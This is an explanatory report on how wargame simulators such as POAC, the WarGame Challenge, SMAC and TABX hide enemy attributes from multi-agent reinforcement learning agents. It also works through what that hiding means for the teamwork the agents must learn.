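# Hiding enemy information from learning agents in wargame simulations, and what it does to teamwork

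## What is a wargame simulation, and how does a team of agents learn to play one?

A wargame represents a military conflict as a game in which two or more sides command units on a map, under rules that determine how the units move, what they can see and what happens when they fire. Armed forces play wargames to prepare operations and to decide what forces and equipment they will need. *AI and Wargaming* (Goodman, Risi and Lucas, 2020), a study for the British defence ministry's science laboratory, describes wargames ranging from seminar discussions and board games to simulations in which a computer works out the result of each engagement. The largest wargames test a whole planned force, including logistics and diplomacy, and can involve hundreds of people. The smallest replay one tightly controlled scenario many times, for instance to compare equipment before buying it. The laboratory commissioned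 the study hoping that AI could make wargames quicker, cheaper or more informative.

The main example here is the WarGame Challenge, a simplified wargame for testing learning algorithms. *More Like Real World Game Challenge for Partially Observable Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Yao, Feng and Yin, 2023) introduces it. Its map is a grid of hexagons. In the basic set-up, a red and a blue side each have three units, called operators: a tank with 10 health points, a "chariot" (the paper's word for a second kind of fighting vehicle) with 8, and an infantry unit with 7. Whether a shot hits is random. A tank hits an enemy vehicle with probability 0.8 and takes off 1.2 points; a chariot hits with probability 0.7 but takes off 1.5, so it does slightly more damage per shot on average (1.05 points against 0.96). An operator can see an enemy only within a certain distance, and terrain in some hexagons shortens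 this distance. Wargamers call the resulting uncertainty the fog of war. The game ends after 600 time steps, or earlier if one side has lost everything, and the learning side wins if it has more health left than its opponent.

Military institutions build and use such simulations. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025), from the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and the Naval Postgraduate School, uses a simulation on a hexagonal grid called Atlatl. A learning program picks an objective area for a group of three units, and hand-written scripts control each unit's movement and fire. Black and Darken combined the two because, by their account, learning programs had so far done well in small combat simulations but poorly in large ones. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, October 2026) reported that US Marines and other service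 members would soon play simulated battles, with drone swarms and carrier strike groups, against an AI-controlled adversary.

### Learning by trial and error

The learning programs use reinforcement learning. At each time step, an agent, the part of the program that makes decisions, receives an observation, which is a list of numbers describing what it can perceive. It picks an action, and the simulation returns a reward (one number) and the next observation. In the WarGame Challenge, the reward is the health the enemy has lost minus the health the agent's own side has lost. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and learning means adjusting it to collect as much reward as possible over a whole game. The designer chooses what goes into the observation. In *AGAMOTTO*, a US Army prototype for trying out squad plans in simulation, the learning agents receive only their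 own coordinates and the expected coordinates of the objective (Corbett, 2026).

Many algorithms learn by way of Q-values. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward that follows if the agent takes action *a* after the history *h* of everything it has observed and done so far. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard update, which the algorithm applies after each step:

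Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

Here *r* is the reward just received, *h′* is the history one step later, and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available to the agent at that point. The discount factor γ makes distant rewards count for less, and α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Suppose a tank's Q-value for "shoot enemy 2" is 2.0. The shot hits for 1.2 points, and the best Q-value in the new situation is 1.5. With γ at 0.9, this experience gives a value of 1.2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 2.55, and with α at 0.1, the estimate rises from 2.0 to 2.055. After enough games, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value. A second family of algorithms adjusts the policy directly. These algorithms usually also train a critic, a network that estimates how good the current situation is and is used only during training.

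The history *h* matters when enemy information is hidden. If an enemy drives behind a ridge, it disappears from the next observation but is still on the map. An agent with a reactive policy, which uses only the current observation, loses track of it. An agent with a recurrent policy, which carries a memory from step to step, can still remember it. Amato notes that reactive policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, and that they do well mainly where little of importance is hidden or where the past is no help. The agents in the WarGame Challenge are recurrent, with a memory of 64 numbers.

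### A team that sees in pieces

Each agent controls one operator, so a side is a team of learners, none of which sees the whole battle. The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Yao and colleagues write it for the WarGame Challenge as a tuple ⟨S, U, P, r, Z, O, n, γ⟩, in which each element corresponds to something in the game.

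- *n* is the number of agents: three in the basic set-up, one each for the tank, the chariot and the infantry.
- *S* is the set of global states. One global state *s* is the complete description of the battle at one moment: position, health, timers and so on for all six operators, red and blue.
- *U* is the set of actions. An operator can move to one of six neighbouring hexagons, shoot at a particular enemy, or stop. The simulator also supplies an action mask, a list of the actions that are legal at that moment. The three agents' choices together form the joint action **u**.
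- *P*(s′ | s, **u**) gives the probability of each next state. It contains the rules of movement and the dice for each shot. If the opponent is a scripted program, its behaviour belongs here too, since from the team's side it is part of the surroundings.
- *r*(s, **u**) is the reward. The team receives one number in common, which makes the problem cooperative: an infantry unit that draws fire so that the chariot can shoot shares in the result.
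- *Z* is the set of possible observations, and *O* is the observation function, which determines from the global state what each agent receives.
- γ is the discount factor from the Q-value update.

Each agent's policy maps that agent's history of observations and actions to its next action, without access to *s* or its teammates' observations.

The most important distinction in this list is between the global state and the observations. The global state contains everything, including an enemy's reload timer, and *O* determines which part of it each agent observes. Removing the reload timer from the observations therefore gives the policies less information without changing the battle or its rules. In theory, this can never help the best possible team, because a policy can ignore any number it receives. Whether it hurts, and by how much, depends on the game. How well a learning algorithm actually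 does with or without the timer has to be tested by experiment.

Partial sight makes the team's problem much harder than it would be for a single commander. If every agent saw the full state, one could compute a single plan for the team and give each agent its part. When agents have separate histories, each needs a rule for every history it might have, and the rules must fit together even though no agent knows its teammates' histories. With two possible observations, two actions and four time steps, one agent has 15 possible histories and so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible policies. By Amato's formula, a team of three such agents has about 35 trillion joint policies. A WarGame Challenge game can last 600 steps. In the worst case, the time needed to find the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP grows essentially doubly exponentially with the length of the game, so practical algorithms look for good policies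 rather than the best one.

### Training with more than the players see

A learning algorithm can use the simulator's global state while it trains the team. In centralised training with decentralised execution, the algorithm learns from that state and all agents' histories, but each finished policy plays using only its own agent's observations. Amato knows of no formal definition of this approach, and he includes in it any use of information or coordination during training that is unavailable during play. The approach suits wargames well because the simulator must already track the enemy's hidden data to run the battle.

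Three algorithms recur in the experiments. QMIX learns a Q-value for each agent and, during training, uses the global state to combine them into a value for the whole team. The team's value never falls when one agent's value rises, so when each agent picks the action with its own highest Q-value, the team's value is also highest. MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation) improves the policies directly in small steps, using a critic that receives the global state during training. IPPO, the independent version, takes the same small steps but gives each agent its own critic, which receives only what that agent observes.

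### StarCraft as the test bed

Few researchers have run controlled experiments on hexagonal wargames, and most of the evidence comes from combat in the game StarCraft II. In *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, or SMAC, Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) left out the game's economy and kept micromanagement, the fine control of individual units in a fight. One agent controls each unit, and the game's own scripted AI controls the enemy. An agent can see units up to a distance of nine and shoot them up to a distance of six. The 14 scenarios range from two units against a single enemy to battles such as 27 marines against 30. To win when outnumbered, the agents must learn techniques such as focus fire, in which several units shoot the same enemy until it is destroyed and then turn to the next, ideally without wasting shots on a target that is already dying.

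A weakness of SMAC was that every game of a scenario began with the same units in nearly the same places. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that received only the time step and their own identity number. These blind agents failed completely in only four scenarios, and in many of the others a team could do well by replaying a memorised sequence of moves. Their replacement for SMAC, *SMACv2*, draws the unit types and starting positions at random for each game and gives each unit type its own sight and attack range. The blind agents learned no good policy on any of its maps.

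Both versions run the full StarCraft II program, which is slow. Rutherford, Ellis and colleagues (2023), in *JaxMARL*, rebuilt the fights as SMAX, which models units as discs on a plane and runs entirely on a graphics processor. They measured training 31 times faster than on SMAC for a single run, and up to 40,000 times faster with many runs in parallel. To gain this speed, they dropped some unit types and details such as the rechargeable shields that protect some StarCraft units. *Oryx* (2025) has since tested a learning method on SMAX with teams of up to 30 units, and *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) includes four SMAX scenarios.

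Results from StarCraft may not hold in the wargame. StarCraft weapons do nearly fixed damage, whereas the outcome of every shot in the wargame depends on chance. In SMAC all agents act simultaneously, but in the asynchronous version of the wargame an infantry unit needs five time steps to cross a hexagon that a tank crosses in one. The test beds also hide different information. Unlike the WarGame Challenge, SMAX gives agents the reload timer of every enemy in view.

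### Two ways of not knowing an enemy

The first is limited sight, where an enemy is missing from the observation because it is too far away or concealed by terrain. *The Partially Observable Asynchronous Multi-Agent Cooperation Challenge* (POAC; Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2021), the predecessor of the WarGame Challenge, gives an example. An opponent can normally see a tank from up to 10 hexagons away, but only from up to 5 if the tank is in concealing terrain. If a red tank in the open is 9 hexagons from a blue tank in concealing terrain, blue sees red but red does not see blue. Red can change this, for instance by driving closer.

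The second is the hidden attribute, a fact that the simulator withholds even while the enemy is visible. When the red tank drives close enough to see the blue one, red's observation includes the blue tank's type, position and health, but not how long blue must wait before its next shot, which red operators blue can see, or which of them it can hit. Driving closer or asking a teammate would not reveal this information, because the simulator withholds it from every red agent. Yao and colleagues describe it as confidential and present the omission as faithful to wargaming, where a commander can see an enemy vehicle without knowing the state of its gun.

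This report is about hidden attributes. In the WarGame Challenge, they always occur together with limited sight, so we cannot tell from a poor win rate alone which of them caused it.

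## What exactly does an agent see of itself, its teammates and its enemies?

In POAC and the WarGame Challenge, an observation is a row of numbers in a fixed order. The agent's own operator comes first, then its teammates in order of their ids, then the enemies in order of theirs, and finally the time step. Yao and colleagues describe this order in the 2023 paper on the WarGame Challenge. In the 2021 paper on POAC, Yao and colleagues list the fields one by one and mark whether each belongs to the observation, to the global state or to both:

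| Field | Numbers | Own operator and teammates | Enemy | Global state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (red or blue) | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Id | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Type | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hexagon | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Health | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Move time | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Stop time | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Reload time | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| Opponents it can see | 3 | yes | no | yes |
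| Opponents it can attack | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| Total per unit | 14 | 14 | 5 | 14 |

Move time is the number of steps since an operator began its current move, and stop time is the number since it stopped. Reload time is the pause after a shot. The last two fields each have one entry per opponent, so a red tank has three entries for the blue operators it can see and three for those it can shoot.

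The simulator divides each number by its maximum value. If red's tank has hit the blue tank three times, the blue tank has 10 − 3 × 1.2 = 6.4 health left, and a red agent that sees it receives its health as 0.64. That agent also receives the blue tank's colour, id, type and hexagon, and nothing else about it.

This list leaves out an operator's speed, its damage, its chance of hitting and the distance from which others can see it, for friend and enemy alike. The agent has to infer these from the type number, by learning over many games what a tank or an infantry unit can do. This works as long as each type has the same properties in every game.

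Terrain is missing too, although Yao and colleagues offer map features as an option. Without them, an agent can learn which hexagons give cover only by associating each hexagon's number with what happens there, so its policy is specific to the map it trained on.

The position is also a single number, although a map has two dimensions. If the simulator counts hexagons row by row, then on a map with rows of 23, a step along a row changes the number by 1 and a step to the next row by about 23. No field gives the distance to an enemy. The fields listing whom each operator can see and attack give an agent the results of its own side's range checks, but it would have to learn to work out the enemy's.

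### Counting what is missing

With three operators a side, each agent sees 58 numbers, made up of 42 for the friendly units (3 × 14), 15 for the enemies (3 × 5) and 1 for the clock. The global state has 85 because it includes 14 numbers for each enemy instead of 5. The simulator therefore withholds 27 numbers from each agent, nine per enemy. Eighteen of the 27 describe which units the enemies can see and attack, and only three are reload times.

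The 2023 paper names the same ten fields for friends and the same five for enemies, so the count should carry over to the three-against-three games of the WarGame Challenge. It changes with the size of the teams. For a side of *n* operators facing *m* enemies, with one place per opponent in the sight and attack fields:

length of the observation = n(8 + 2m) + 5m + 1

numbers withheld = m(3 + 2n)

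One variant of the WarGame Challenge sets five operators against three. By these formulas, each agent on the larger side gets 86 of the 125 numbers in the global state and each agent on the smaller side gets 80, so the outnumbered agents also have less information.

The row has 58 entries, but an agent often has fewer facts than that. The network's input must have a constant length, so when an enemy is out of view or destroyed, its entries stay in the row but carry no information about it.

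### The operators and their timers

How much a withheld timer could tell an agent depends on the rules for moving and shooting. In POAC, each side has one operator of each type, with these properties:

| Property | Tank | Chariot | Infantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Hexagons per time step | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Enemies can see it from | 10 hexagons | 10 | 5 |
| Enemies can attack it from | 7 hexagons | 7 | 3 |
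| Damage to a tank or chariot | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Chance of damaging a tank or chariot | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Damage to infantry | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of damaging infantry | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Reload after a shot | 1 step | 1 | 1 |
| Halt needed before a shot | none | 2 steps | 2 |
| Guided shot | no | yes | yes |

A guided shot is an attack that two operators carry out together. The chariot and the infantry can do this. The tank cannot, but it is the only operator that can shoot while moving.

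Every operator in POAC reloads in one step, so hiding an enemy's reload timer conceals only a one-step pause. Hiding its stop time matters more, because a chariot must stand still for two steps before it can fire. In a single observation, a blue chariot that has just stopped six hexagons away looks identical to one that has waited there for ten steps, with the same type, hexagon and health, but only the one that has waited can fire at once. An agent with memory could tell them apart by comparing the chariot's hexagon from one step to the next, which a reactive policy cannot do.

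In the standard variant of the WarGame Challenge, withholding enemies' timers from an agent hides almost nothing. All operators move at the same speed, one hexagon per step, and Yao and colleagues set both the reload and the preparation time to zero, so an enemy's reload timer is always zero. Their unit tables show the same zeros for two other variants, the five-against-three game and a game in which operators can split into smaller units and merge again. A fourth variant makes shots much more random, so that one hit can destroy an enemy outright, but otherwise mostly keeps the standard settings. Only the asynchronous variant, which keeps the name POAC, has reload and preparation times that are useful to hide. In the other variants, the hidden attributes that still matter are whom the enemy can see and whom it can attack.

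*Asynchronous Credit Assignment for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) modifies POAC because only infantry movement took more than one step in the original game, which made the timing too uniform for the paper's purpose. It slows the tank to 0.5 hexagons per step and the chariot to 0.3. In this version, a tank needs two steps to reach the next hexagon, and its hidden move time would show whether it is about to arrive.

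### Maps and opponents

POAC has six scenarios, all with the same three operators on each side:

| Scenario | Map | Concealing terrain | Guided shots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 × 23 | no | no |
| 1 | 13 × 23 | yes | no |
| 2 | 17 × 27 | yes | yes |
| 3 and 4 | 27 × 37 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 67 × 77 | yes | yes |

The learning side plays against one of three scripted opponents. The first rushes to the centre of the map and attacks, the second waits in ambush near concealing terrain, and the third sits in cover for long periods and uses guided shots. The WarGame Challenge has three maps for each of its five variants. It keeps the rushing and ambushing opponents but leaves out guided shots.

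Limited sight affects the game much more in some scenarios than in others. On a hexagonal grid, 3r(r + 1) + 1 hexagons lie within distance *r* of a given one, counting that one, which makes 331 for r = 10. A tank in the open on the largest map, which has 5,159 hexagons, is therefore visible from about 6 per cent of them. In the middle of the smallest map, it is visible from almost everywhere. The simulator withholds the same 27 numbers about hidden attributes in all six scenarios, so comparing scenarios can show the effect of more or less fog (mixed with that of a larger map) but not the effect of hiding attributes.

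The same scenario number can refer to different scenarios in different papers. Liang and colleagues number their five scenarios from 1 to 5. Their scenario 1 has no concealing terrain, like the original scenario 0, and their scenario 5 uses the 27 × 37 map, not the 67 × 77 map. Two win rates for "POAC scenario 5" may therefore come from quite different games.

### Who sees whom

The range at which one operator sees another depends on the one being seen. Operator *i* sees enemy *j* if the distance between them is at most D(j), where D is 10 for a tank or chariot and 5 for infantry. Concealing terrain reduces D for any operator standing in it. Attack range also depends on the target. An operator can attack a tank or chariot from up to 7 hexagons away and infantry from up to 3, provided it can see the target.

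The two tanks in the example are 9 hexagons apart. D is 10 for the red tank, which is in the open, and 5 for the blue tank, which is in concealing terrain. Blue's agent therefore receives the red tank's five fields, while red's agent receives nothing about the blue tank. The red tank's place in blue's sight field is on, but its place in the attack field is off because 9 is more than 7.

Suppose red now drives towards blue, one hexagon per step. Blue can shoot from distance 7, but at distances 7 and 6 red cannot see blue and so cannot shoot back. The blue tank appears in red's observation only at distance 5, where both can fire. Throughout, the global state includes an entry showing that blue can see the red tank. Red could have used it as a warning, but it is one of the 27 numbers that red's agent never receives.

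Infantry has a similar advantage even without help from terrain. It sees a tank from 10 hexagons away, while the tank sees it only from 5. According to the published distances, the infantry can shoot at the tank from 7 hexagons, and the tank can shoot back only from 3. The advantage is small in practice because an infantry shot at a tank does only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 points of damage on average. The infantry would need about 18 shots to destroy the tank, which can close from 7 hexagons to 3 in four steps.

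In SMAC, every unit has the same sight range, so if one unit sees another, the other sees it too. SMACv2 gives each unit type its own range, which can break this symmetry. The wargame breaks it by design, so a unit that sees an enemy cannot assume that the enemy sees it, which makes the enemy's field of view useful to know.

### A teammate out of sight

It is unclear whether an agent still receives data about a teammate that is out of sight. In the 2021 paper, Yao and colleagues write that agents can observe other units, allied or enemy, only if both are alive and within sight range. Taken literally, this means an agent loses data about a distant teammate just as it does about a distant enemy. But their list of fields includes all teammate data in the local observation unconditionally, and the sight field has places for the three enemies but none for teammates. The 2023 paper repeats the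 general rule about sight range, then describes teammate data as a regular part of the row.

The general sentence matches the rule in SMAC, where distant teammates disappear from an agent's observation, and the wording may have come from there along with much of the experimental set-up. The field list is more specific to the wargame and suggests that teammates are always included. The second reading is more likely, but only the simulator's code can confirm it, and anyone interpreting teamwork on this benchmark should check.

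Suppose the sight rule applies to teammates too, and the red tank and the red infantry set out together in the same direction. The tank moves one hexagon per step and the infantry one every five steps. After seven steps the tank is 7 − 1 = 6 hexagons ahead and can no longer see the infantry, which is visible to it only within 5 hexagons. The infantry can still see the tank. For most of a 600-step game, the tank's agent might then not know where its slowest teammate is or whether it is still alive.

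If teammates are always present, the three agents share nearly all their information. The clock and the 42 numbers about friendly units are the same for all three, apart from the order of the numbers, so their observations can differ only in the 15 numbers about enemies. When all three red operators see all three blue ones, each red agent has the same facts, and the team is close to a single commander who lacks the enemy's hidden attributes. When only the infantry sees a blue tank, the other red agents can learn this from a switched-on entry in the infantry's sight field, but they do not receive the tank's hexagon, so they do not know where it is. That entry would be useful to a chariot trying to take part in a guided shot.

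This amounts to an instant radio link that never fails and shares each operator's health, timers and list of targets, but not the positions of the enemies that operator has found. Real units would more likely report the enemy's position than their own reload time.

### The reasons for withholding

The 2021 paper marks the enemy fields as absent from the observation and gives no reason. In the 2023 paper, Yao and colleagues cite confidentiality and realism, and call the other enemy attributes "not directly accessible". This wording leaves open the possibility that an agent could infer some of them.

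Realism justifies some of these choices better than others. A tank crew plausibly cannot see whether an enemy gun is loaded. But whether an enemy vehicle is moving is among the easiest things to notice about it, and the simulator hides both the move time and the stop time. It also gives an enemy's exact remaining health, to a fraction of a point, and never mistakes one type for another, which no observer of a real battle could do. This looks more like a game rule that keeps each side's status data private than a model of what a scout could make out. It can still be a reasonable rule for a benchmark, but results obtained under it are weak evidence about what information a real force would need.

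### Where SMAC and TABX draw the line

In SMAC, an agent receives the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of each teammate and enemy within range, but not their reload timers. SMAC's agents therefore get less information about their own side than the wargame's agents do, at least if the wargame always reports teammates, and they have no radio link to make up for it. SMAX, however, does include enemies' reload timers.

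TABX is a battle simulator built for speed and easy modification, with nine types of unit and zones of lava, swamp and bush. Lee, Oh and Lee (2026), in *TABX*, describe an observation that contains nearly everything about any visible unit. A unit sees only what lies in a fan-shaped area in front of it and has to turn to look elsewhere. For each unit in that area, friend or enemy, the agent receives the following:

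- health and maximum health;
- relative position, the direction it faces, its angle of sight and its speed;
- attack range, attack damage and how far it has reloaded;
- the size and mass of its body;
- whether it is alive, which team it belongs to and whether the observer can attack it.

The simulator replaces the data for any unit the agent cannot see with zeros. A teammate behind the agent therefore disappears from its observation just as an enemy would, although a bush hides a unit only from the opposing team. The agent also receives the position, shape and strength of each terrain zone, which the basic wargame observation leaves out. The global state contains the same information for all units, including those the agent cannot see.

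| Fact about an enemy in view | POAC and WarGame Challenge | SMAC | TABX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | as a hexagon number | relative to the observer | relative to the observer |
| Health | yes | yes | yes |
| Type | yes | yes | no, its properties instead |
| Reload timer | no | no | yes |
| Range and damage | only by way of the type | only by way of the type | yes |
| Whom it can see | no | no | not listed, but its facing and angle of sight are |

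TABX is probably this open because its designers want to change the units from game to game. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained agents on units whose health, speed and damage varied, then tested them on units they had not encountered. A type number would be of little use there, because a type would no longer have fixed properties. The wargame can leave damage and range out of the observation only because they never change within a scenario.

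The reload timer is also more useful in TABX. The reload setting runs from 1.5 for the assassin, the quickest attacker, to 10 for the cannon. The cannon does 80 points of damage, so one shot can destroy an archer, which has 40 health. An agent that sees a cannon start to reload can use that time to close in. In POAC, where every operator reloads in one step and no single shot is decisive, the timer would be much less useful. Adding or removing it would therefore test something different in each simulator, even though the field has the same name.

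Lee and colleagues do not intend TABX as a model of real combat, and they warn against reading its results as evidence about military capability, so they did not need to ask what a commander could plausibly know. The WarGame Challenge's designers wanted a benchmark closer to real conditions, and they chose its enemy fields accordingly. TABX assumes that any agent that sees a unit knows its condition. The wargame assumes that teammates share status data freely and that none of it reaches the enemy. In SMAC, an agent learns everything it knows about other units, on either side, through the same sensors.

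The simulators also have to fill the slots for a unit that an agent cannot see, and the choice of filler matters because zero can be a real value. In POAC's coding, zero means red for colour and tank for type, so an unseen enemy filled in with zeros would look like a red tank with no health. A network can learn to recognise this pattern, but only through training. PolyEnv, a strategy-game environment for models and bots, avoids the ambiguity. PolyEnv's *Maps And Fog Of War* explains that each tile has a visibility number, which is 0 for a hidden tile, and that all the hidden tile's other numbers are −1.

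PolyEnv also has attributes that become known during play. According to PolyEnv's *Game Data And IDs*, a player learns which city an enemy unit came from only after discovering that city. POAC and the WarGame Challenge have no attributes of this kind. They leave an enemy's timers out of the observation for the whole game, no matter how long the team watches that enemy or from how close.

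## When does hiding an enemy attribute change what a team must learn?

Leaving a number out of an observation does not always deprive the agent of the fact. A red agent that has watched a blue chariot stand on one hexagon for ten steps can conclude that the chariot is ready to fire, although no field gives its stop time. Other missing facts would make no difference even if the agent had them. Ellis and colleagues allowed for both possibilities when they defined meaningful partial observability in the SMACv2 paper. By their definition, hiding an enemy attribute matters for teamwork only if it passes three tests:

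- The attribute affects which action is best for one of the agents, now or later.
- That agent cannot infer the attribute from what it has seen.
- A teammate knows the attribute or can find it out.

What a team must learn depends on which of the three tests the attribute fails. The team can ignore an attribute that affects nobody's choice. If every agent can infer the attribute alone, each may need a memory, but they have nothing to tell one another. If nobody on the team can find it out, the agents have to do whatever works best on average. Hiding the attribute can then still lower the team's score, but it gives the agents no reason to signal. Agents benefit from conveying information through their actions and reading it from their teammates' actions only when the attribute passes all three tests.

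The definition also assumes some randomness. Ellis and colleagues point out that if every game starts the same way and nothing in it depends on chance, a fixed sequence of moves can do as well as any other policy, so it does not matter what the agents observe. In the wargame, chance enters with the shots. A settings file fixes the starting hexagons in POAC, so if the scripted opponent makes no random choices, the enemy approaches the same way in every game until someone fires. Up to that point, red can memorize the enemy's hidden timers.

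Ellis and colleagues found little meaningful partial observability in the original SMAC, because units see further than they can shoot and so the agents in a fight mostly see the same enemies. They therefore added a harder mode to SMACv2, the extended partial observability challenge. In its recommended setting, only the first agent to spot an enemy ever sees it, even if the enemy later comes close to the others. They also had to remove the action mask, because it showed each agent which enemies it could attack and so revealed part of the hidden information.

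### Why private information makes the problem hard

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) compares how hard it is to compute the best plan depending on what the decision-makers can observe. If one decision-maker sees the full state, the computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If it sees only part of the state, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. With two or more agents who have separate observations (a Dec-POMDP), the problem is complete for NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time), so no polynomial-time method can exist for it. The doubly exponential worst case for Dec-POMDPs is based on this result.

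Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. Two agents each receive a random position on a large grid and choose a tile for it without seeing the other's position. The team loses a point if the two choices could not belong to one consistent tiling, for example if the positions are neighbours and the tiles do not fit together. The agents can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both policies follow the same complete tiling, so finding the best policies amounts to tiling the whole grid. If both agents saw both positions, the problem would be easy, since they would need only some pair of tiles that fits for each pair of positions. The teammate's position thus passes all three tests, because it affects which tile is best, the agent cannot infer it, and the teammate knows it.

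Bernstein and colleagues also considered a third agent that sees everything but has only one action available. Together, the team then knows the full state, but the problem is exactly as hard as before because that agent can neither act on the information nor pass it on. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that communication left the worst-case complexity unchanged in every class of problem they studied, although sharing information can improve a team's performance.

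These are worst cases, and a battle with three operators on each side may be much easier. They do explain why an attribute hidden from the whole team poses a different kind of problem from one that a single member knows. If all red agents saw the same things and none could see blue's timers, red would face the same problem as a single commander with incomplete information. That problem is hard, but much easier than the one faced by a team whose members observe different things.

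### What trained teams show

Ellis and colleagues gave no way to measure how much meaningful partial observability a game contains. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) tried to supply one in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (multi-agent reinforcement learning). They trained IPPO and MAPPO teams with and without memory on 37 scenarios from several benchmarks. Memory reliably helped in 16 scenarios, including all 12 from SMAX, the fast StarCraft imitation. Since SMAX does not hide reload timers, its agents must have used memory for something else, perhaps to track enemies that had gone out of sight.

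Tessera and colleagues estimated what they call private information flow between teammates, which is how much one agent's history helps to predict a teammate's action beyond what the teammate's own history already predicts. They detected it in 26 of the 37 scenarios. In SMAX, they found it in 6 of the 9 maps modelled on SMAC and 2 of the 3 modelled on SMACv2. Because the proportion is the same, they suggest that the SMACv2 redesign may not have had its intended effect.

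This measure is hard to interpret because, in decentralised play, an agent's action depends only on its own history and on chance. Once that history is fully accounted for, a teammate's history would not help predict the action, however much the two agents rely on each other. Positive values must therefore come largely from approximations in the estimate. They are some evidence that the agents' behaviour is linked, but they do not show that one agent holds a fact that another needs. The comparison with and without memory is easier to interpret because it shows directly that the past contained useful information.

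### Which of POAC's hidden fields can an agent infer?

The following argument is derived from the rules that Yao and colleagues published in 2021, not from experiments. It applies to POAC and the asynchronous variant of the WarGame Challenge. In the standard variant, the timers already fail the relevance test.

**Stop time.** An agent with memory can count how long a chariot has stood still, because a moving chariot changes hexagon at every step. This is harder with infantry, which takes five steps to cross a hexagon. A blue infantry unit that has been on the same hexagon for three steps may have halted, or it may be more than halfway to the next one.

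In the version of POAC by Liang and colleagues, this difficulty also applies to the vehicles. A chariot moves 0.3 hexagons per step, so it needs more than three steps to reach the next hexagon. An observer has to wait that long to be sure from an unchanged position that the chariot has halted. By then, a chariot that stopped on arrival has finished its two-step preparation. Slowing the vehicles therefore also makes the hidden stop time harder to infer, even for an agent that never loses sight of the enemy.

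**Move time** matters in the original POAC only for infantry, because a vehicle completes its move in a single step. An agent that sees an infantry unit enter a hexagon can predict when the unit will reach the next one if it keeps moving.

An agent can work out an enemy's **reload time** if it knows when the enemy last fired. But the observation has no field for enemy shots, so an agent learns of a shot only when it or a teammate loses health. If the target is a vehicle, the size of the loss shows which type of unit fired: a tank takes off 1.2 points, a chariot 1.5 and infantry 0.8. If the target is infantry, a chariot and an infantry unit both take off 0.8, so the agent cannot tell which of them fired. It also cannot tell a miss from no shot at all. This uncertainty is brief, though, because reloading takes only one step.

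**Whom the enemy can see and attack.** Whether an enemy sees a red operator depends on the distance between them and on the red operator's type and terrain. A red agent has its own type and hexagon, and it has the enemy's hexagon while the enemy is in view. If training has taught it the distances between hexagons and where the cover is, it could calculate the enemy's sight entry without memory. It could calculate the attack entry the same way, assuming that this field reflects only sight and range.

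An agent that has been watching a visible enemy can, in principle, recover nearly everything POAC hides about it. The agent needs memory to recover the timers, but memory cannot fill gaps in what the agent saw. If a chariot disappears behind cover and reappears a few steps later, the agent no longer knows how long the chariot has been standing still. If an enemy stays out of view, the agent can work out the enemy's field of view only from the last position it remembers, which is out of date as soon as the enemy moves.

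### What a chariot's stop time is worth

Suppose a red tank is 8 hexagons from a blue chariot, and both are in the open. They can see each other but are one hexagon too far apart to shoot. The tank can make a short raid. In step 1 it drives to distance 7, in step 2 it fires, and in step 3 it drives back out while its gun reloads. If the chariot was already standing still, it can return fire in step 2. If it moved in step 1, it must stand through steps 2 and 3 before it can shoot, and by then the tank is out of range. (This assumes that an operator misses one step after each shot.)

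On average, the tank's shot does 0.96 points of damage and the chariot's does 1.05. Raiding an unready chariot is therefore worth +0.96 in health difference, and raiding a ready one is worth 0.96 − 1.05 = −0.09, so the chariot's stop time changes the result by more than a point.

Knowing the stop time is worth much less. If the chariot is equally likely to be ready or unready, a tank that cannot tell should raid anyway, for an average of 0.435 points. A tank that can tell raids only when the chariot is unready, which gives 0.96 / 2 = 0.48. The information adds just 0.045 points because it changes the tank's decision only when the chariot is ready, and raiding a ready chariot loses very little.

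Suppose there is also a blue infantry unit beside the chariot. Red spotted the infantry earlier, and it is ready to fire. It does 0.56 points of damage on average to any tank that comes into range.

| Blue force | Raid, chariot unready | Raid, chariot ready | Best without knowing | Best with knowing | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chariot alone | +0.96 | −0.09 | 0.435 (always raid) | 0.48 | 0.045 |
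| Chariot and infantry | +0.40 | −0.65 | 0 (never raid) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The chariot's readiness changes the outcome by 1.05 points in both rows, but knowing it is worth more than four times as much in the second, where the right decision depends on whether the chariot is ready. Even there, the knowledge is worth only 0.20 points, less than 1 per cent of the 25 health points each side starts with. It would be worth more to a tank with 1.5 points or less remaining, which a single hit from the chariot would destroy.

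The result also depends on the settings. An illustrative table of operator properties in the 2023 paper by Yao and colleagues gives the chariot a 0.6 probability of hitting a vehicle instead of 0.7. Its average damage then falls to 0.9, so a raid on a lone chariot yields a net gain even when the chariot is ready (0.96 − 0.9 = +0.06). The tank should therefore always raid, and the stop time fails the test of relevance in this situation. Because a change of 0.1 in one hit probability can make a hidden attribute irrelevant to the decision, results about the value of a hidden field may not carry over between versions of the wargame.

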